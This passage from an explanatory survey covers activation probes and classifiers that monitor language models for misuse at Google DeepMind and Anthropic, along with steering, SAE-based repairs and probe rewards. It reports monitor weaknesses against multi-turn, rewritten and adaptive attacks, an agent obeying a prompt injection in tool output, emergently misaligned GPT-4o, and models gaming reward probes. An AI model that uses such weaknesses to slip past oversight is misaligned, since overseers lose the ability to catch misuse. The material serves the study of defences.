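No prompt appears in more than one column. The ordinary short requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for validation and testing came from another. In the long prompts, a short request comes before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts average over 900,000 tokens.

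The team set each probe's threshold on the validation data. It weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. It gave false alarms on security questions less weight than missed attacks.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

A linear probe gives one score per token, and the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest solution is the mean:

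$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the length of the prompt. Suppose the 20 tokens of an attack score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean score is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1. The mean probe missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of long ones.

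An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It first passes each activation through a small feed-forward network, which gives $y_j$, and then computes a weighted average for each of several heads $h$:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

Even with attention weighting, a suspicious token can lose most of its weight if the input is long enough. If $q_h \cdot y_j$ is 10 for one suspicious token and 0 for all others, that token gets 96 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, but only about 2 percent among 900,000. The attention probe missed 88 percent of long attacks.

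MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, keeps only the highest value for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

With MultiMax, harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but a longer prompt is more likely to produce a stray high value. MultiMax missed 0.4 percent of long attacks and raised false alarms on 7.76 percent of ordinary long requests. A version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82 percent.

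The design that the team selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of $w = 10$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, this is

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a prompt asking it to classify each request. All figures are percentages.

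| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, short security questions | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.07 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 4.70 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 44.78 |
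| Rolling window | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 |

An ordinary attention probe can therefore handle long prompts if it is trained on some, but that training took 22 times the resources. A probe with a better formula did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. The choice of design also mattered far more than the random starting point. Training each probe from 100 starting points and keeping the one with the lowest validation error helped much less than replacing the mean probe with the best design.

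The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program, to try about 2,500 designs. The team examined two of them, and both contained something like MultiMax. The final design performed about as well as the rolling-window probe, and the data don't show which is better.

An attention probe does not need to store a million activations to compute its average. When token $n+1$ arrives with attention score $s_{n+1}$ and value $v_{n+1}$, it updates the old average $A_n$:

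$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j \leq n+1} e^{s_j}}$$

The probe keeps the average and the running sum for each head and discards the activation. The rolling version also has to store the last ten tokens' scores and values.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues put the cost of the selected probe at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. The probe was slightly worse overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted test error of 2.64 percent against 2.04. A cascade combines the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score $f$:

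$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & f \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & f \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

To choose the thresholds, the team first sends every validation example to the language model. It then reassigns the examples with the most extreme scores to the probe, taking them from whichever end of the score range adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies examples that the language model got wrong.

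The cascade made the fewest errors when it passed about 8 percent of cases to Flash, and passing on more made the results worse. If those cases are of average length, this takes about a twelfth of the computation needed to check everything with Flash. A setting that used roughly a fiftieth of Flash's computation also had a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving in computation is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of computation.

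### What the Gemini probes still miss

The selected probe missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks and 42 percent of the rewritten ones, about twice as many as Flash. Better formulas solved the problem of length but not of distribution shift in general, where users' prompts differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage also requires training on varied data. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps adjusting a prompt to get past the monitor. A probe therefore helps catch casual misuse but gives little protection against a determined expert.

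The study also covers only what users send and does not test whether a probe could stop an answer halfway through. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, and the share of alarms that are correct in live use remains unknown.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's system does check the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe joins the activations of all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $\psi_t$, computes a score from it and averages the last 16 scores:

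$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The average prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. In live use, a running average that needs only one stored number replaces it.

Training is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. A harmful answer may begin with a perfectly harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score there too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by the probe's own score:

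$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. If the token scores in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the low scores on the first two tokens add almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the loss on the highest-scoring token, which is the closest to a false alarm.

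On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, which suggests that Google's single-layer probes may have room to improve. The probe and a text classifier shared fewer errors than two text classifiers did, so averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

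The final system uses both advantages. The probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a combined score:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran the system alongside the live service on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic for further checking, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent. The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange, and about an eighth as much as a cascade of two text classifiers.

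The system with the probe refused 0.05 percent of traffic. That is far below the 0.38 percent refused by an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, published in 2025, but above the 0.036 percent refused by the cascade of two text classifiers. The probe's clear benefit was therefore that the system needed less compute, rather than that it refused less traffic.

The evidence on robustness is promising but limited. Hired testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older cascade, which had no probe. At the older system's rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so this result does not show that the new system is stronger.

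Google DeepMind and Anthropic arrived at similar designs independently, according to the January selection of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a series of research summaries. Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the company was deploying probes that flag possible misuse while the model writes and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic.

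### Personal data at Rakuten

Google and Anthropic can read their own models' activations, but their customers cannot. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require this access. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. A probe looks for these details in the activations of a separate, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reads each message in parallel with the model that answers.

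This "sidecar" arrangement works with any answering model, including a closed one, and updating that model does not affect the probe. But the sidecar can only detect what is in the text, so it would be useless for finding out whether the answering model has recognised a test.

For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train on real customers' messages, so it used synthetic ones in English and Japanese and relied on the result carrying over to Rakuten's traffic. An SAE on layer 12 turned each activation into feature strengths, which a classifier used to decide whether each token was personal data and, if so, what kind. On real messages, this worked better than probes on the raw activations, whereas Google DeepMind found the opposite when it tested SAEs on harmful intent. Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference, including the large gap between synthetic and real messages,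 a smaller dictionary and a task that concerns single tokens instead of whole prompts. With English text alone, the SAE had no advantage.

The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96 percent, while the same Llama model scored 51 percent when given the task as a written instruction. Larger language models with similar accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much as the probe. Rakuten deployed it in what Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for a language model. All of these figures come from Goodfire, the vendor. It also reported that DeBERTa, a small text model the team fine-tuned for the task, found as many exact matches as the SAE probe, and more items when partial matches were counted.

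### A worked example of false alarms

Personal data is common in customers' messages, while requests for help with a serious attack are rare, and rarity changes what an alarm means. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe detects 90 percent of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of the others. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

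$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.005 \times 999{,}900} \approx 1.8\%$$

About 56 of every 57 alarms are false. A company that blocked users on this evidence would mostly punish innocent people.

Suppose a second classifier, which takes more compute to run, checks the flagged requests. It recognises 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones. The result is 81 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 62 percent. The second classifier has to process only about 5,100 requests, or 0.5 percent of the traffic.

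The 1 percent figure is probably optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary short requests but 14 percent of harmless security questions. At the higher rate, the second stage would confirm 700 false alarms.

The second stage also misses nine harmful requests that the probe had caught. The company could compensate by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then caught 98 percent of harmful requests and flagged 5 percent of harmless ones, the company would find more harmful requests but have many more cases to check.

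| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Second stage confirms 1% of harmless requests | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Second stage confirms 14% of harmless requests | 81 | 700 | 10% |
| Lower probe threshold, second stage confirms 1% | 88 | 500 | 15% |

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05 percent amounts to 500 flags per million exchanges. If 100 in a million exchanges were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. Nobody outside the company knows how many exchanges are actually harmful.

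False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may check them at every step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how false alarms accumulate. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40.1$ percent. A false-alarm rate that looks acceptable per message can therefore be too high per task.

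Even measuring a low rate takes a good deal of data. To be 95 percent confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is below $\alpha$, one needs at least

$$m \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - \alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases, and none of them may exceed the threshold. For 5 percent this is 59 cases, and for the 0.5 percent in the example it is 598. The cases must also resemble real traffic, which is hard to guarantee.

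### How much synthetic data does a probe need?

Companies rarely have enough real examples of the behaviour they most want to catch, so they ask a language model to write some. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many are enough by training probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. The probes were trained to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the conversations, and the main tests used Gemma-3-27B.

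When the prompt described the expected conversations in detail, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving noticeably at 110 to 170 training examples, and most probes for harmful replies stopped at 110 to 350. Probes for instruction following needed at least 350, and half of them were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the first two groups and by up to 0.21 for the instruction-following probes.

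To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ the starting level, $U$ the level the curve approaches and $k$ its steepness. At $n = m$ the probe has made half of its total gain. The median $m$ was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions. What the probe had to detect, and in which kind of conversation, mattered far more than which model wrote the examples.

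The probe for following instructions needed training examples of every kind of conversation because what it learned from one kind transferred less well to the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation recognised the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but for following instructions the figure was 0.80. A reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing without cause, contradicting a document or drifting off the subject. For any one kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 examples of that kind brought half the gain, whichever property the probe had to detect.

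A team can run this check before deployment by listing the kinds of conversation it expects, generating some of each, training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. If the results are good, a few hundred examples may be enough, but if they are poor, more examples of the same kind will help little. Google's training set, which had 41 multi-turn attacks, may have covered them too thinly, since the selected probe missed a quarter of such attacks in the test.

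These AUROC scores are not enough to judge whether a probe would work in a product where misuse is rare. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples across all thresholds, but a company has to choose one threshold that produces very few false alarms.

### Do activations add anything to the text?

In one of Gao's tests, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read a tool's output that contained a prompt injection, and probes predicted whether the agent would carry out the injected instruction. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. The main monitors' thresholds were set for 10 percent false alarms but produced 18.7 to 20.0 percent, because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, which makes false alarms more likely than in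 a single attempt.

The study also asks whether activations predict more than the text. In principle they cannot. A model computes its activations from the text it has received, by a fixed rule, so they contain no information about the outcome that the text lacks:

$$A = f_\theta(O) \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

$O$ is everything in the input, $A$ the activation, $Y$ the outcome and $I$ the information that $A$ adds about $Y$ once $O$ is known. This assumes an ideal observer who could work out anything that follows from the text, including what the model would compute from it. Real classifiers are limited, and the model may already have extracted what they need.

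Gao therefore compared practical monitors in four settings. The table shows the share of positive cases detected at a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms:

| What the monitor predicts | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation is high-stakes | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will follow an injected instruction | 5.3% | 2.6% |
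| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

Activations helped in the first two settings. But in the first, the text monitor used only simple features of the words, so a stronger one might have done as well. In the third, the difference was one case out of 38, and neither monitor was usable. The fourth had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, fewer than the 59 required. Activations slightly improved the ranking there, but the difference could be due to chance.

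Rakuten's results support the same conclusion. Reading the Llama model's activations with a probe worked much better than asking the model, but a small text model trained for the task did at least as well as the probe. On such tasks, a probe helps by making useful information easy to obtain, and a good text classifier can sometimes obtain the same information.

### When a text classifier is the better choice

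A company that cannot read its model's activations needs a text classifier or a sidecar. If the company has one stable task and plenty of labelled text, fine-tuning a small text model is often simpler than running an 8-billion-parameter sidecar for a single probe. Goodfire admits that in some situations you shouldn't use probes. A sidecar makes more sense when the company wants to detect many properties, because each new probe needs little training and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

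Text classifiers also suit a service that changes its answering model often. A probe on that model needs testing after every update and may need retraining, whereas a text classifier can stay in use unless the new model writes very differently.

The rules a monitor enforces can also change. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. A probe trained under the old rule would need new labels and probably a new training run. If the monitor were a prompted language model, someone could edit its instructions and repeat the tests the same day.

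The error rates for multi-turn and rewritten attacks suggest that a language model is also the safer choice where the meaning depends on a long conversation or unusual wording. A service with few requests may be able to check them all with a language model. At high volume, a first stage that uses less compute becomes necessary, but it does not have to be a probe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system for biological risks starts with a fast text classifier that only decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a model that uses more compute then examines those that are.

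## Can partial understanding help to steer, debug and train a model?

A monitor doesn't change the model, but developers also want to change how a model behaves, find out why it misbehaves and train it to do better. They can already write a prompt, fine-tune the model or test its behaviour. Methods that work on activations need deeper access than a prompt does, so they have to achieve something that the existing methods don't.

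### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a direct comparison on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and used every method to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

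$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores 0.

The table shows average scores and how well each method detected the concepts in text. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train only a small number of added parameters.

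| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
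| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting leads overall because of its results on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT scored about 0.77. The two scored about the same on the smaller model. The SAE average was 0.165, the same as if 11 of every 100 answers had scored 1.5 and the rest had scored 0.

As in the OmniLens test of toxicity, methods that were good at detection were not always good at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. Using labelled examples to choose a better SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

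The concepts in the comparison came from automatically written labels of SAE features, which put SAEs at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, steering with its feature produces the wrong concept and scores 0. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

### The reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labelling features differently. They used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They labelled a feature with a tag if the feature was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and seldom in other posts. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

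With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B scored about as high on several forums as LoRA had in *AxBench*. It still scored lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also repeated the original test on 100 random features with their old, automatically generated labels, and the scores were about as low as before.

The claim that SAEs match LoRA is less well supported, because the LoRA score comes from the old concepts and nobody retrained LoRA on the new ones. The new concepts seem to be easier, since prompting also improved on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the SAEs' ratings for the presence of the concept rose almost to the level of prompting's, which easier concepts alone would not explain. Their point is fair and suggests that many features control the concepts that good labels describe.

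But their procedure starts from features and finds concepts that fit them. A developer usually starts from a concept, and the SAE may have no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

Steering makes more sense where a prompt would defeat the purpose. In Anthropic's subtraction experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the prompt "this is not a test" might well have made the model more likely to treat the situation as a test. Model size is no longer a barrier to steering, since Goodfire has steered the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking.

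### Why too strong a push damages the text

In *AxBench*, stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well with every steering method. A small example shows one reason. Suppose an activation has three numbers, which stand for the new concept, the subject of the conversation and the grammar of the sentence:

$$x = (0, 4, 3), \qquad v = (1, 0, 0), \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \alpha v$$

Before a layer processes this vector, normalisation rescales it. If it always rescales to a length of 5, the original $x$ does not change. With $\alpha = 2$, the steered vector $(2, 4, 3)$ becomes about $(1.9, 3.7, 2.8)$, so the concept is present and the rest has hardly changed. With $\alpha = 20$, the vector $(20, 4, 3)$ becomes about $(4.9, 1.0, 0.7)$. Steering did not directly change the subject or grammar components, but the next layer receives both at about a quarter of their former strength.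 The model may then write about the bridge in broken sentences, or repeat its name.

The push can also activate features that have nothing to do with the concept. For a small push along a feature direction $d$, the change in another feature $j$ at a later layer is roughly

$$\Delta z_j \approx \alpha\, (g_j \cdot d)$$

where $g_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. If $g_j \cdot d = 0.1$ and feature $j$ is 0.3 short of becoming active, a push of 2 leaves it off and a push of 4 switches it on. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, many will overlap a little with any given direction.

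### Can developers predict the side effects?

Teams normally discover side effects by steering with a feature on many texts and measuring what else changes. Duan (2026) tried to predict them from properties of the feature that can be computed beforehand, in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. These properties include how close the feature's direction is to those of other features, which other features tend to be active at the same time, and how broadly its direction affects the scores of output words.

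Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured each feature's stability and collateral. Stability is high if a feature changes the output in the same direction in different texts. Collateral is the number of later features that move noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. He then trained a regression on some features, used it to rank others, and tested on new texts how those it predicted to be clean compared with those it predicted to be messy.

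| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy | Clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Collateral, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Collateral |

In Llama, steering with the features ranked as clean had about a quarter less collateral effect. The ranking therefore has some value, but what it improves and which property is most informative both depend on the model. A team would have to test steering with a few hundred features in its own model to train the regression before it could skip testing the rest.

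The study's tests also differ from steering in practice. Duan steered the model only at the last token of each text, used a single fixed strength in most tests, and measured the change in the model's predictions instead of having it generate text. The groups contained only 25 to 32 features. It is still unclear whether clean features lead to better answers at the strengths people use.

### One fault from diagnosis to repair

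Multilingual models sometimes switch to the wrong language in the middle of an answer, a fault known as code-switching. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in Alibaba's Qwen models, starting with a single bad answer and ending with a change to training. The report accompanies a free set of SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, which have 1.7 to 35 billion parameters.

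In one case, a Qwen3 model replied partly in Chinese to an English prompt. The team ran the answer through a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by strength. One of the strongest responded to Chinese text, and when the team suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English.

So far this shows little, since a feature for Chinese should be active on Chinese text. The team then looked at the tokens before the switch. In five models, the feature's value rose gradually over several tokens and peaked at the first Chinese one. Next, the team subtracted the feature's direction from the final layer at the token just before the switch. The model switched to Chinese less often, and stronger subtraction had a larger effect. Subtracting the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the switch, but it doesn't explain why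 the feature's value rises. The cause may lie in the training data.

A server could subtract the direction from every answer, but Deng and colleagues wanted a lasting repair. They added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \sum_{s} \text{ReLU}\big(r_s(x) - m_s\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, $r_s(x)$ is the reading of a Chinese feature $s$ before the SAE applies its cut-off, and $m_s$ is the feature's average reading in the language of the text. If the average on English text is −0.5 and the reading on an English token is 1.5, the penalty is 2. The penalty is zero when the reading is at or below the average. Chinese texts are exempt, so the model can still learn to write Chinese.

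The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method.

| Model and unwanted language | Fine-tuning alone | Plus GRPO | Plus another penalty | Plus feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
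| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The feature penalty worked best in every comparison, but for Chinese in the larger model it was barely better than the alternatives. In a million answers, 6,600 would still contain Chinese, compared with 7,000. In a separate run on 110,000 examples, the penalty also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about 2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The two alternatives lowered it by more than a point.

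A behavioural test as simple as searching answers for Chinese characters would have found this fault without an SAE. But the penalty uses a signal for every token of correct English text, which such a test could not have supplied. Deng and colleagues don't compare their method with the crudest remedy, blocking Chinese characters in answers that should be in English.

Comparing two models can also locate the cause of a problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow field. It compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found one associated with toxic characters. Steering with this feature could increase or reduce the malicious behaviour. Behavioural tests had revealed the problem, and the features helped explain why training on one subject affected behaviour on many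 others.

### What else Alibaba tried

*Qwen-Scope* covers several further uses, all tested by the team that made the SAEs.

One use is to check whether a benchmark contains more questions than it needs. The team counted how quickly new questions stop activating new features, and used this to estimate the smallest number of questions that would still rank models in the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the results of testing 26 versions of a model. Both quantities tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may account for part of the agreement. Size can't explain all of it, since SuperGPQA has over 26,000 questions but showed little redundancy.

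Features can also show which benchmarks overlap. About 63 percent of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are also active on the harder MATH set. This overlap doesn't justify the team's conclusion that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, because two problems can activate the same features and still differ in whether a weak model solves them.

To detect toxic text, the team used a simple rule that flags a text if any of a few chosen features is active. The rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 on English, and kept about 99 percent of its original performance with a tenth of the labelled data. The features transferred fairly well from English to Russian and French but poorly to Amharic. The results include no comparison with a linear probe or a text classifier, so they don't show that the SAE was needed.

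The most useful of these tests concerns training data for safety. The team listed safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, had a language model write examples for them, and kept only those that did activate the intended feature. It then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus one of several safety sets:

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
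|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without feature targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

A model trained on 8,000 examples chosen by their features was nearly as accurate as one trained on 120,000. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than with the other small sets, so "better safety" overstates the result, which is mainly a more helpful model.

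Finally, the team used steering to produce bad examples. Models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, but so rarely that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom penalizes it. The team therefore steered one answer in each group of sampled answers towards repetition. Models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters then learned to avoid the fault much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt to steer towards good answers had failed because steering can't supply correct reasoning and may make the text less fluent, though lower fluency does no harm in a bad example. The team did not test whether answers made repetitive by copying a sentence would have worked just as well.

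### Keeping unwanted traits out of a model

Fine-tuning can change a model's character unintentionally. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a way to predict and prevent such changes. The user describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and a language model writes prompts that encourage or discourage it. The persona vector $v$ is the usual difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers.

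To screen a dataset $D$, one compares each training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given by itself:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \big(\bar{h}(x, y) - \bar{h}(x, y')\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over the answer. If the training answers average 3.1 along the vector for sycophancy and the model's own answers average 1.2, $\Delta$ is 1.9, and training on the data will probably make the model more sycophantic. Calculating $\Delta$ for each example shows which ones to remove. A language model can also filter the data by reading it, but in tests on real conversations, the vectors flagged examples that such a filter had missed.

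To prevent a trait, the developer adds its vector $v$ to the model's activations during training. Suppose the data would push the activations by 2 along $v$. If steering already supplies that shift, the weights need little change in that direction to fit the data. The developer removes the vector before deployment. In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this limited the change in traits and preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after training.

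Screening takes more computation than the formula suggests, since the model has to write its own answer to every prompt in the dataset.

### Features as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. A program can check the result of a maths problem, but checking the facts in a long answer usually takes a strong language model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these checks with probes on Gemma 3 12B. The researchers all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

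The system uses four probes. One marks the parts of an answer that make a factual claim, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim seems likely to be false, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes grade retractions and corrections, and the reward is their score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, produced the labels for training the probes by judging the model's answers to questions from a set of about 20,000.

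Training a model against a probe is risky because the model might learn to change its activations instead of its answers. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the reward probes during training on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the trained model's text. The trained model can affect the score only through that text, though it may still learn wording that the probe scores too highly.

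Goodfire reports 58 percent fewer hallucinations than with the original model. For every 100 false claims that the original model would have made, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer prevent later false claims | 35 |
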